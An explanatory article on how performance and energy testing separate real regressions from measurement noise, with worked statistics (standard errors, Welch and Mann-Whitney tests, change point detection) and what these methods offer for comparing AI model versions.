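# Telling Real Regressions from Noise When Comparing AI Model Versions: What Performance Testing Offers

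## Why is a regression hard to tell from noise?

In software engineering, a regression occurs when something that worked, or worked quickly, in one version of a program no longer does in a later one. This is unrelated to regression analysis in statistics. Most teams look for regressions automatically. Under continuous integration (CI), a server builds the program and runs its tests after every commit (a saved set of code changes). If any test fails, the server marks the commit as "breaking", and its author has to repair it. Danglot, Falleri and Rouvoy (2021), in *Can We Spot Energy Regressions using Developers Tests?*, describe this routine and ask whether it could also catch a commit that leaves every feature intact but makes the program use more electricity.

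A performance regression is harder to catch than a functional one. A functional test compares an output with the expected one. For example, it checks whether a sorting routine returns the list in order, and the result normally stays the same if the code does. An energy or speed test measures joules or milliseconds, and no such number is right or wrong by itself, so the team has to compare it with the previous version's number. Danglot and colleagues write this comparison as Δ = E(v2) − E(v1), where E is the energy that the same tests consume on each version, v1 is the older version (the baseline), and v2 is the newer one (the candidate). If a program always used the same energy for the same work, any Δ above zero would be a regression.

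A program's timings can vary much more between runs than within one. Kalibera, Bulej and Tuma, in *Automated Detection of Performance Regressions*, timed daily builds of Mono, an open-source implementation of the .NET platform. One of their tests repeated a Fourier transform many times within each of several runs. Timings from the same run typically differed by a few percent, while timings from different runs of the same build could differ by tens of percent. The larger spread came from conditions that are set when the process starts and hold until it ends, such as random initialization in the hardware. Averaging thousands of timings from one run therefore gives a steady figure that may still be far from the next run's average, and only repeating the whole run reveals the difference. The size of the effect depends on the test. In a second benchmark, which called a remote method over HTTP,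 the spread between runs was only two or three times the spread within them.

A rise in room temperature can also make energy readings drift, and *Systematic Detection of Energy Regression and Corresponding Code Patterns in Java Projects* (2026) lists it among the influences its experiments did not control. Careful engineering helps, up to a point. According to *Creating a Virtuous Cycle in Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2021), engineers at the database company MongoDB automated their performance tests and then worked specifically on reducing their noise, but some noise remained.

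### Versions and scores of AI models

Companies that build AI language models release them in versions too. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the new model its own identifier and lists changes that can break software written for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The name a customer uses does not always identify the version. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a specific model, "gpt-5.6-sol". A product can also change while its model stays the same, if someone rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. When looking for regressions, this counts as a new version as well. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course page, recommends treating it as one by collecting 20 to 50 real tasks, rerunning them whenever the instructions change, and holding back any change that lowers the pass rate until someone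 has reviewed it.

The usual way to compare model versions is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. The score is normally the share of questions the model gets right. A benchmark would work like a functional test suite if the model gave the same answer every time.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, turns these numbers into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. The temperature, T, is a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities spread:

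p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over all tokens j

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely word, while a high one makes the other words more likely. Training material from Neo4j, a database company, illustrates this with three candidate words. The last column below, calculated from the other three, is the chance that two independent draws produce different words.

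| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 62% |

So at temperature 1, the same model with the same prompt would choose a different word at this step about half the time. An answer may take thousands of steps, and an early difference can change the rest of it, sometimes turning a right answer into a wrong one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another, and that a task that passed on one run may fail on the next.

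Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, only partly removes the variation between runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, that outputs vary even then, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The setting is also not always available. Pozo Ramos reports in *temperature* that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

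### Reading a drop from 80% to 78%

Suppose the baseline model answers 400 of 500 benchmark questions correctly (80%) and the candidate answers 390 correctly (78%). The drop could be a real regression or just noise.

The place to begin is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. Here the estimate is the score on these 500 questions, and the value behind it is the score the model would get on all the questions of this kind that somebody might have asked. For answers marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

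SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score and n the number of questions. With s = 0.80 and n = 500 this comes to 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side, the usual 95% confidence interval, runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. The candidate's 78% lies well inside it. (The formula needs a reasonably large benchmark. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that methods of this type give inadequate error bars below a few hundred questions.)

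But the candidate's score is an estimate too, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Miller's formula for the difference between two independent scores combines their standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 2.6 points here. The observed drop of 2 points is smaller than its own standard error. Comparing the models question by question on the same 500 questions would usually be more precise, since both tend to miss the same hard ones, but it requires the individual answers, not just the two totals.

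The p-value expresses the same comparison as the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good. For 80% against 78% on 500 questions, it is about 0.44. Equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in about 44 of 100 comparisons, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The 0.44 is easy to misread as the probability that the two versions are equally good. By convention, many analysts call a difference "significant" when p is below 0.05.

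A serious decline is still quite possible, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 3. The comparison has too little power, which is the probability that a test detects a regression of a given size when there is one. If the candidate is 2 points worse, a test of this kind with 500 questions and a 5% threshold will reach significance only about 12% of the time. The true decline would have to be about 7.5 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, a common standard for adequate power. To detect a 2-point decline that reliably, each model would have to answer about 6,500 questions.

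The effect size, or how large the change is, is separate from how certain we are that the change is real. In the example, the effect size is 2 points whatever the p-value. The same 2-point drop on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark with 14,042 questions, would give a p-value of about 0.00004. The evidence for a decline would be much stronger, but the decline would be no larger and no more harmful to users. A big enough benchmark will make even a drop of a fifth of a point statistically significant, and a team might reasonably decide to accept a drop that small.

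Even on MMLU, neighboring models can be hard to separate. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) used the published scores of nine models to test every pair. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, three were not significant, and the largest of those three was 1.3 points. Each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone, but not after Chandrahas corrected for making 36 comparisons. The correction is fair, since 36 tests at that level would find nearly two "significant" gaps on average among models of identical ability. However, Chandrahas had only the total scores, and comparing individual answers might have separated some of these pairs.

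### Two mistakes and what they cost

A team deciding whether to accept a candidate version may ship one that is worse than the current version. It may also block a sound one because of a false alarm, which is a regression reported when nothing got worse.

False alarms send engineers looking for faults that do not exist, and they delay any improvements in the new version. They are also easy to trigger. The sample code in Anthropic's course page accepts a change only if every task passes, though Anthropic adds that a suite of 20 to 50 tasks may use a lower threshold. An agent that succeeds at each of 50 tasks 98% of the time, independently, will pass all 50 in only 36% of runs, so the strict rule would block it in 64% of runs even if nothing had changed. Developers who get a false alarm every other day will soon ignore the alarms, which will then no longer protect them against real regressions.

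Missing a real regression hurts users first. Before MongoDB moved its performance tests into CI, its engineers tested by hand near the end of each release cycle. *Creating a Virtuous Cycle in Performance Testing at MongoDB* reports that this took a large effort and often either delayed the release or left customers with a slower product.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, in the spring of 2026 to three separate changes. The complaints started in early March, with the first change, and were at first hard to tell from the ordinary variation in user feedback. A later change was an instruction telling the model to keep its text short. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and shipped it on April 16. When engineers later ran a broader set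 of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The post gives neither the number of questions behind the 3% nor a standard error, so a reader can't judge how clearly that evaluation alone established the decline. The episode does show that a clean result on one set of tests is weak evidence against a regression, since those tests may not measure what got worse.

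With a fixed amount of data, reducing false alarms means missing more real regressions, and vice versa. In the example with 500 questions, a team that tightens its threshold from 5% to 1% gets fewer false alarms, but its chance of catching a true 2-point decline falls from about 12% to about 4%. If it instead blocks every candidate that scores at all below the baseline, it will catch that decline just over three-quarters of the time, but it will also block nearly half of all candidates that are exactly as good as the baseline. Only better measurement can reduce both errors, and each additional question or repeated run adds to the computing bill. The right threshold depends on what is at stake, so it should differ between a chatbot that may have become slightly wordier and a model that may have become more willing to help with a cyberattack.

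Performance engineers have dealt with this trade-off for two decades and have established routines for it. They repeat runs, plot the results as boxplots, discard outliers and apply significance tests before they raise an alarm. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that MongoDB had far fewer false alarms after it began searching each test's whole history for points where the results shift. Practice in AI evaluation is less settled. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* finds that evaluators often treat models as if they were deterministic and have adopted the available statistical remedies unevenly.

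AI developers can't simply borrow the routines of performance testing, which were designed for programs that do the same work on every run and vary only in how much time or energy they use. A model's work itself varies from run to run. Its score is a count of right and wrong answers to a limited sample of questions, and a single run can be expensive. Which of the routines still reliably tell regressions from noise under those conditions, and which need changing or replacing?

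## How do energy tests decide that a code change made a program worse?

EnergyTrackr is a free tool that measures the energy use of each commit in a program's history and flags the commits where it changed. Researchers at the University of Namur and Delft University of Technology built it and tried it on 3,232 commits from three Java projects. Their paper, *Systematic Detection of Energy Regression and Corresponding Code Patterns in Java Projects*, describes the steps and thresholds in enough detail to estimate how often the procedure would raise a false alarm.

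The readings come from energy counters built into the processor. Intel calls its version RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), and the Linux utility perf can read it. EnergyTrackr records the energy the processor uses while the project's whole test suite runs, rather than measuring each test separately, because brief background activity distorts a longer measurement less. The counters exclude the disk and the network adapter, so EnergyTrackr may miss a commit that mainly increases their energy use.

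### Making two versions comparable

Most of the measurement routine follows a guide that Luís Cruz, one of the researchers, published in 2021. EnergyTrackr first turns off the computer's power-saving features and fixes the processor's clock frequency. It then lets the processor warm up, because the efficiency of a processor that has been idle changes until its temperature settles.

Next comes a stability check. The tool takes five readings as a baseline, then 30 more, and gives each of the 30 a modified z-score:

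z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

Here x is the new reading, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the readings' distances from their own median. The tool stops if any score exceeds 3.5. Suppose the five baseline readings are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 joules. Their median is 100 and their distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD is 1. A new reading of 105 joules scores 3.4 and passes, but a reading of 106 scores 4.0, so the tool halts the session.

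The factor 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as standard deviations when the readings follow a bell curve. The tool uses medians because a single extreme reading barely changes them. If the last of the five readings were 150 instead of 102, the MAD would still be 1, but the standard deviation would jump from 1.6 to about 23, and a check based on it would pass almost any change.

EnergyTrackr also groups commits into batches and runs the test suites within each batch in random order. Suppose it instead ran the baseline 15 times and then the candidate 15 times, while a warming room steadily raised all readings by 3% over the session. The candidate's average would be 1.5% higher even if the code were identical. If single readings otherwise vary by about 1%, a significance test would typically give a p-value below 0.001. In random order, the warming affects both versions about equally,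 so it adds some noise but no longer biases the comparison.

Heat from one run can also carry over into the next, and a processor that gets too hot slows itself down. Cruz's guide recommends resting for about a minute between runs. EnergyTrackr saves time by monitoring the temperature and pausing only when it is too high. Jsoup, a library for reading web pages, has the most commits of the three projects, and its test suite takes about three seconds. The researchers estimated 27.5 hours for 15 runs of each of 2,200 commits. A minute's rest after each run would have added about 23 days.

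The default is 30 runs per commit. The researchers cut this to 15 for Jsoup and for fastexcel, a library for Excel files, after comparing the two settings and finding very close results. But fewer runs reduce the test's power. With 30 runs of each version, a test at the 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. With 15 runs, the difference has to be about 1.06 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

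### Five levels of decision

EnergyTrackr filters out brief dips in the history as outliers, then compares each commit with its neighbor and assigns it a level. A commit gets the highest level whose rule it meets, even if it fails the rule for a lower level.

| Level | Rule | What it is meant to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Welch's t-test gives p < 0.05 | Differences that noise could easily produce |
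| 2 | Cohen's d is above 0.2 | Differences that are small compared with the noise |
| 3 | The median changes by at least 5% ("major" from 10%) | Changes too small to matter in practice |
| 4 | The median rises by at least 5% of the baseline ("critical" from 10%) | Treating an improvement as a problem |
| 5 | The commit message contains a keyword such as "performance" | Overlooking commits that developers themselves linked to performance |

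Welch's t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (m2 − m1) / √( s1²/n1 + s2²/n2 )

where m is the average energy of a version, s the standard deviation of its readings, and n the number of runs. Unlike the older t-test, it does not assume that both versions are equally noisy, which is useful because a code change can alter the noise too. Suppose the baseline averages 190 joules and the candidate 192, with 15 runs each and a standard deviation of 2 joules. The standard error is 0.73, t is 2.7, and the p-value is about 0.01, so the commit reaches level 1.

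Cohen's d divides the same difference by the standard deviation of single readings. Here d is 2/2 = 1, which EnergyTrackr classes as a large effect because it is above 0.8. But 192 joules is only about 1% more than 190, so the commit fails level 3. On a machine with twice the noise, the same 2 joules would give a d of 0.5. Cohen's d measures the size of a change relative to the noise, so a team that cares about the electricity bill also needs the percentage.

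Level 2 adds nothing with these settings. For two versions with n runs each, t equals d × √(n/2). With 15 runs, a difference is significant only if t is above about 2.05, which means a d above 0.75. With 30 runs, d must be above 0.52. Any commit that passes the t-test is therefore already well above the 0.2 threshold for level 2, and it would take nearly 200 runs per version before level 2 could reject a commit that passed. The published counts closely match this, with 705 of the 710 significant changes reaching level 2 or higher.

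Level 4 is in effect level 3 restricted to increases. The paper presents it as an absolute change in joules, but sets the thresholds at 5% and 10% of the baseline.

Trivial changes can be assigned Level 5, the highest level. One fastexcel commit raised energy use by only 1.2%, from 644 to 652 joules, but was assigned Level 5 because its message contained the word "benchmark". A keyword may help a developer choose which flagged commit to open first, but it is not evidence that the program got worse.

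### How many of the flagged commits could be noise?

The table shows the results for the three projects. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the number of false alarms expected at the 5% threshold if no commit had changed energy use.

| Project | Commits | Significant changes | Increases among them | Minor (under 5%) | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jsoup | 1,944 | 216 | 124 | 190 | 97 |
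| univocity-parsers | 788 | 381 | 189 | 376 | 39 |
| fastexcel | 500 | 113 | 61 | 104 | 25 |
| Total | 3,232 | 710 | 374 | 670 | 162 |

At a threshold of 0.05, noise alone will produce a "significant" result in one in 20 comparisons. Over 1,944 comparisons, that is about 97 false alarms, which could account for up to 45% of the flagged commits in Jsoup. Chandrahas corrected for this when comparing nine AI models, but the EnergyTrackr researchers did not.

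The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For Jsoup this gives 0.05/1,944, or about 0.000026. With 15 runs per version, a difference would have to reach about 1.8 standard deviations to count, instead of 0.75. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole history would be at most 5%, but the test would miss many more small regressions. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged commits. It may suit a team that has time to inspect a few commits that caused no regression.

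Multiple comparisons can't explain the results for univocity-parsers, a collection of text-file readers, where almost half of all commits came out significant. Some of these commits probably did change the test suite's energy use, if only by adding tests. Possibly, all the runs of one commit also shared some condition that differed for the next commit. Kalibera and colleagues found this kind of problem in Mono, where conditions set at the start of a run affected every timing within it. If something similar happens when EnergyTrackr builds a commit or starts a new batch, repeating the test suite 30 times will not average it out, and the t-test result would look like a real change in the code.

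Of the 710 significant changes, 670 (94%) were minor, and 28 of the 3,232 commits raised energy use by 5% or more. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain those 28. If single runs vary by 2%, the difference between two medians of 15 runs has a standard error of about 0.9%, so a 5% change is more than five standard errors. The size threshold at level 3 therefore seems to protect against false alarms better than the significance test does.

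Level 3 also excludes real changes smaller than 5%. When the researchers inspected 20 flagged commits by hand, they linked several such changes to specific edits. For example, one commit cut energy use by 4.3% by leaving a function early when there was nothing to process, and another cut it by 2.7% by looking up a table entry once instead of twice. Regressions of the same size would not reach level 3. Ten commits that each add 1% would together raise energy use by more than 10%, but none would reach level 3.

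The paper is also inconsistent about its rules. In one place it says that a commit can count as a significant change even if its readings do not follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that the t-test assumes, but in another it says that the analysis excluded such commits, including some interesting ones. Leaving out the 301 affected commits would lower the expected number of false alarms in Jsoup from 97 to about 90. The counts for the levels are also slightly inconsistent, since 33 Jsoup commits have level 3 as their highest level but only 26 changed by 5% or more.

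### Measuring the same code twice

A direct way to find the false alarm rate is to measure one version twice and treat the second set of readings as if it came from a new version. The same team, Maquoi, Bechet and colleagues, did this more or less by accident in *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026). They measured 1,932 commits across five Java projects, with 30 runs per commit on a single dedicated server. They found 341 significant changes, again without correcting for the number of comparisons. Noise alone would produce about 97.

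They mainly wanted to test a faster search. EnergyTrackr normally measures every commit. The new method divides the history into stretches and measures only the first and last commit of each. If the two differ, it splits the stretch in half and repeats the process. This cut the number of commits measured from 1,932 to 230, and the time for one project, maker, from 18 hours to 2. The method can miss a regression if an improvement in the same stretch cancels it out.

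Nearly all of those 230 commits already had readings from the full search, so the researchers could compare two sets of 30 runs on identical code. They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the readings rather than their averages, with a significance threshold of 0.05.

| Project | Commits measured twice | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| maker | 34 | 3 |
| fastexcel | 49 | 2 |
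| classgraph | 33 | 0 |
| modelmapper | 66 | 17 |
| simple-openai | 48 | 48 |

In the first three projects together, 5 of 116 commits differed, close to the 6 expected from noise, so the measurement routine works as it should for these projects. For modelmapper the rate was 26%, about five times the rate expected from noise, and for simple-openai every commit used less energy the second time. Maquoi and colleagues don't identify the cause, but since the code was the same, something else must have changed between the two sessions.

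If the simple-openai developers had compared a new commit with a baseline stored from the first session, the shift could have hidden a real regression or even made it look like an improvement. Comparisons within a session were much more reliable. When the researchers ranked the commits by energy use, the two sessions gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.986, where 1 would be identical). Testers should therefore measure the baseline again alongside each candidate, in shuffled order, even if they already have good readings for it. In *E-Compare*, a master's thesis at Delft, Hagen (2024) argues that energy tests are often unclear because they lack a comparable baseline. Hagen's tool compares energy consumption to look for regressions in software updates.

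Both papers treat a high share of normally distributed readings as a sign of stable measurements. The simple-openai results are a good reason to doubt this. About 84% of the project's commits passed the normality test in the full search and 79% in the faster one, yet all 48 repeated commits differed. Readings can be normally distributed on one day and still center on a different value the next.

AI developers can run the same check by evaluating one model version twice, treating the second evaluation as if it came from a new version, and counting how often their procedure reports a regression. Each check requires an extra evaluation, but it tests the whole procedure and captures the effects of noise sources that nobody has thought of.

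The check would be especially useful in the cloud, where a team usually can't hold the clock frequency constant or keep other customers' programs off the same machine. Many CI systems also don't give programs access to the processor's energy counters, which EnergyTrackr needs.

### Testing only what the commit changed

Even a real increase in energy use may not be a regression in the program. In Jsoup, one commit that upgraded JUnit, the library that runs the tests, raised the tests' energy use by 6.1% and reached level 4. People who use Jsoup in their own software never run those tests. Because EnergyTrackr measures the entire test suite, it can't separate such changes from changes in the program. Failing tests can also distort the results, since a test that stops early may use less energy. The first EnergyTrackr study did not record how many tests passed, while the later one excluded commits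 with failing tests.

The 2021 protocol of Danglot and colleagues avoids much of this by selecting, for each commit, the tests that execute a line the commit deleted from the old version or added to the new one. It then drops any test the commit modified, runs the rest several times on both versions, and calculates the change in energy for each test. If the ranges of readings from the two versions overlap, the result is inconclusive.

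Single tests are often very short, which makes their energy readings less stable. The protocol therefore starts by measuring how stable the readings are, using the standard deviation and two relative measures. The first is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. A standard deviation of 1 joule gives a coefficient of 10% for a test that uses 10 joules on average and 1% for a test that uses 100. The second is the quartile coefficient of dispersion, (Q3 − Q1)/(Q3 + Q1), where a quarter of the readings lie below Q1 and a quarter above Q3. It is less sensitive to a few extreme readings than the coefficient of variation.

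The protocol then has to combine the tests into one verdict. Simply adding up their changes can give zero even when most of them got worse. Danglot and colleagues use the example of a commit that changes two lines. Five tests run the first line, and each now uses x joules more. One test runs the second line, and it uses 5x joules less. The sum is zero. The protocol instead weights each test by how large a share of all executions its lines account for, which is 5/6 for the first line and 1/6 for the second:

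5 × (5/6) × x − (1/6) × 5x ≈ 3.3x

The result is positive, so the protocol would mark the commit as "breaking". Whether that is right depends on how people use the program. The protocol gives the most weight to the lines that run most often in the tests, but developers write many tests for code that is complicated or easy to break, which users may rarely run. If users run both lines equally often, the commit saves a lot of energy. Danglot and colleagues acknowledge that unit tests may represent real workloads poorly, but consider the weighting a reasonable approximation for giving developers a hint.

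The most useful part of the protocol measures how many regressions the tests miss. Researchers insert into the program a function that generates random numbers until it has consumed a set amount of energy. The program's output stays the same, but the researchers know exactly where the regression is and how large it is. If they insert 100 regressions of a given size and the tests detect 70, the power for that size is about 70%. EnergyTrackr's developers considered inserting known regressions but chose to study only real project histories, so their results don't show what share of real regressions the tool catches.

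Danglot and colleagues published the finished study in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2024. According to *Systematic Detection of Energy Regression and Corresponding Code Patterns in Java Projects*, the study used up to 100 repetitions and suggests that developers' tests can identify energy regressions, though how well depends on the configuration.

Khrouf, Shatnawi and Rouvoy later repeated the study at Berger-Levrault, an international software publisher, to see whether its findings held in a company's own CI. They report that developers' tests reliably identified energy regressions there and that the energy and performance readings were stable. Rouvoy also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. The team checked the detected regressions by hand, which helps guard against false alarms but can't reveal regressions the tests missed.

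## How are latency regressions found in a long series of noisy builds?

Latency is the time a program takes to respond, for example to load a page or answer a database query. The work takes some minimum time, but background processes and competing programs can delay a response by almost any amount. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* that this gives latencies a skewed distribution, with most values close together and a long tail of slow ones. With few runs, one very slow run can move the average more than a real regression would, which makes tests that compare averages less reliable.

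### Comparing two builds

Sitespeed.io, a free tool that measures how fast web pages load, compares the order of the measurements instead. Its documentation page *Compare* recommends the Mann-Whitney U test for this. Suppose five page loads take 100, 102, 103, 105 and 160 ms on the baseline build and 104, 107, 108, 110 and 112 ms on the candidate. The average falls from 114 to 108 ms only because one baseline load took 160 ms.

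The Mann-Whitney test compares each candidate load with each baseline load, for 25 pairs in total, and U is the number of pairs in which the candidate is slower. The candidate's 104 ms load is slower than three of the baseline loads, and each of its other four loads is slower than four of them, so U = 3 + 4 × 4 = 19. If the builds were equally fast, U would average 12.5. There are 252 ways to divide ten different values into two groups of five, and 28 of them give a U of 19 or more, so the p-value for "the candidate is slower" is 28/252, or 0.11. The result would be the same if the slowest load had taken 1,600 ms instead of 160.

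Cliff's delta turns the same count into an effect size:

delta = (pairs where the candidate is slower − pairs where it is faster) / all pairs

In this example, delta is (19 − 6)/25 = 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1. By the customary cut-offs, which Costa and colleagues list, a delta below 0.147 is negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium, and anything higher large. The effect here is large but not significant, because five loads per build are too few. With 21 loads each, the number in sitespeed.io's sample commands, the same delta would give a p-value of about 0.002.

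Hedenskog (2024), one of the creators of sitespeed.io, monitors Wikipedia's speed and sends an alert only if a change is both statistically significant and large enough. In one case, the median time until something appeared on the screen rose by 67 ms, or 8.3%, but the test found no significant difference. Hedenskog describes a large Cliff's delta as a regression that many users would clearly notice, but a tiny change can also produce a large delta. If every baseline load took 800 ms and every candidate load took 801 ms, delta would be 1, its maximum. Like Cohen's d, delta measures a change relative to the noise. Sitespeed.io now also reports the Hodges-Lehmann shift, the median of all the pairwise differences, which is 1 ms in this example.

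The choice of baseline also matters. Hedenskog first compared each test with the previous one, but a regression then set off only one alert because it became part of the next baseline. The current routine is to measure a baseline every Sunday, when few code changes go out, and use it all week. This keeps the alert on, but the baseline can be six days old, and the energy readings for simple-openai showed how much results for identical code can shift between sessions.

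### Why MongoDB stopped comparing pairs of builds

MongoDB's first automated system compared each performance result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release. It flagged any result more than 10% worse. Daly and colleagues report that most tests varied by less than 10% from run to run, but some varied by 20% or more.

A fixed threshold works badly under these conditions. Suppose single results have a standard deviation of 5%. The difference between two of them then has a standard deviation of 7.1%, so with a 10% threshold, comparing two runs of identical software would trigger a false alarm about 8% of the time. A thousand tests would produce about 80 false alarms per round, while a real 5% regression would trigger an alarm only 24% of the time. Even then, the alarm would often identify the wrong commit, because a small regression crosses the threshold only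 once noise pushes the result in the same direction.

Over five months, the system opened 2,393 tickets. Engineers reduced these to 160, of which 24, or about 1% of the original tickets, reflected an actual change in performance. Setting a separate threshold for each test helped somewhat, but the engineers still missed small regressions and spent much of their time on false alarms.

MongoDB's *Using Change Point Detection to Find Performance Regressions* (2023) explains that the team wanted to know which code changes had altered performance, but had been testing whether two versions differed by more than 10%. Change point detection, which finds where the distribution of measurements in a series shifts, addresses the first question using results the team already has. With 30 results on each side of a commit, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.3%, compared with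 7.1% for one result on each side, so a 5% regression is nearly four standard errors.

### The E-divisive method

MongoDB chose an algorithm called E-divisive means, which Matteson and James published in 2014. It needs no training data and does not assume a normal distribution. The algorithm cuts the series into an earlier segment X with n results and a later segment Y with m results, and calculates the distance between them:

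E = (2/(nm)) Σ |Xi − Yj| − (2/(n(n−1))) Σ |Xi − Xk| − (2/(m(m−1))) Σ |Yj − Yk|

The first sum covers all pairs with one result from each segment. The other two cover all pairs within X and all pairs within Y. So E is twice the average distance between the segments, minus the average distance within each. If both segments come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and E is close to zero. The algorithm then weights E by the lengths of the segments:

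Q = (nm/(n+m)) × E

The method calculates Q for every possible split and picks the split with the highest Q. Suppose ten successive builds have latencies of 100, 102, 101, 99, 103, 110, 112, 109, 111 and 113 ms.

| Split after build | Average distance between segments | Within X | Within Y | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.71 | 1.33 | 5.90 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 9.17 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 40.0 |
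| 6 | 8.83 | 4.33 | 2.17 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 7.62 | 5.81 | 2.67 | 14.2 |

The best split comes after the fifth build, where Q = 2.5 × (20 − 2 − 2) = 40. Even pure noise has a best split, so the algorithm checks how high Q goes by chance. It shuffles the ten latencies, finds the best split of the shuffled series, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose best Q is at least 40. Here, that happens only when a shuffle puts all five fast builds in one half and all five slow ones in the other. Of the 252 possible divisions into halves, 2 do this, so p is 0.008.

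After accepting a change point, the algorithm searches both segments in the same way and stops when no split passes the test. MongoDB requires at least three results per segment. Each half in the example has only five, too few to split again, so the search ends with a single change point at the sixth build.

In the same example, the algorithm needs three slow builds to detect the regression at the 5% significance level. After one, it can't calculate E, because a single result has no distances within its segment. After two, p can't fall below 0.095, because chance alone would put both slow builds together at one end of the series in 2 of 21 cases. After three, p is 2/56, or 0.036.

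The weight nm/(n+m) also favors splits near the middle of the series. With 100 results, it is 25 at the center but only about 1 at either end, so the algorithm is likely to miss a regression fixed within a few builds.

### What MongoDB gained

In a trial on five months of results, the algorithm found every regression that the engineers had already tracked. The team also inspected ten change points that matched no ticket. Two were real changes that everyone had missed, four were noise, and four were unclear.

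In production, the system reported 12,321 change points over three months in 2019. Many tests shifted at the same commit, so the engineer on duty had only 178 commits to review. Those commits led to 79 separate tickets, or roughly one for every two commits, compared with one useful ticket in 100 under the old system. These figures count only what engineers considered worth tracking, so they leave out any regression that everyone missed. But the improvement is too large for differences in counting to explain.

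This approach delayed alerts, which typically came five to six days after the commit in MongoDB's main performance project. The company also didn't test every commit, so an engineer often had to run the tests on the skipped commits to find which one caused the regression.

E-divisive handles noise well when it is independent from run to run, but not when it persists. If a cloud provider's machines slow down for a week, the results look like a regression. MongoDB therefore runs "canary" tests, whose results depend only on the test system. If a canary result shifts, engineers treat all results from that run as suspect and repeat the run.

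### Hunter and Apache Otava

Engineers at DataStax, another database company, built a tool called Hunter on MongoDB's code. In *Hunter*, Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) found that random shuffling made the original algorithm's results unstable. When they ran the algorithm 100 times on the same series of MongoDB results, it found three change points in 50 runs, four in 43, and none in the other 7. MongoDB's production system hides this problem by keeping a record of every change point it has reported.

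*8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava* (2025) attributes the instability to the usual practice of using only 100 shuffles, so few that a single shuffle can decide whether a change point counts as significant. If the exact p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 100 shuffles is typically off by about 0.02.

Hunter replaces the shuffling with Student's t-test, which is faster to compute and gives the same result every time it runs on the same data. It also divides a long series into overlapping windows, so that a short regression makes up a larger share of the data in its window. In October 2020, a change to the network code reduced the throughput of DataStax's database for 11 days before developers reverted it. The shuffling version detected the drop in 15 of 30 runs, and Hunter detected it in all 30.

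The t-test's p-value is only correct if someone chose the split before seeing the data, but Hunter tests the split that looks best. In a window of 30 results that are pure noise, the best of about 25 possible splits will pass a 5% test far more than 5% of the time. The shuffling test avoids this because it also searches each shuffled series for its best split. Hunter finds many more change points than the original, and Fleming and colleagues concede that it is subjective whether all of them are meaningful.

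The tool can filter out changes too small to act on, such as those below 5%. A stricter significance threshold also greatly reduces the number of change points reported. On a demonstration series of 365 results in *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava*, the tool found 47 change points at a threshold of 0.2, 31 at 0.1, 9 at 0.01 and 6 at 0.001.

To test Hunter against known answers, its developers ran a database benchmark and added network delays at chosen moments. They compared it with two established algorithms, PELT and DYNP, on 45 series. The table averages their published F1 scores by the number of changes in the series. F1 combines precision (the share of reported change points that are real) and recall (the share of real ones that the algorithm reports):

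F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Changes per series | Hunter | PELT | DYNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Two | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Four | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

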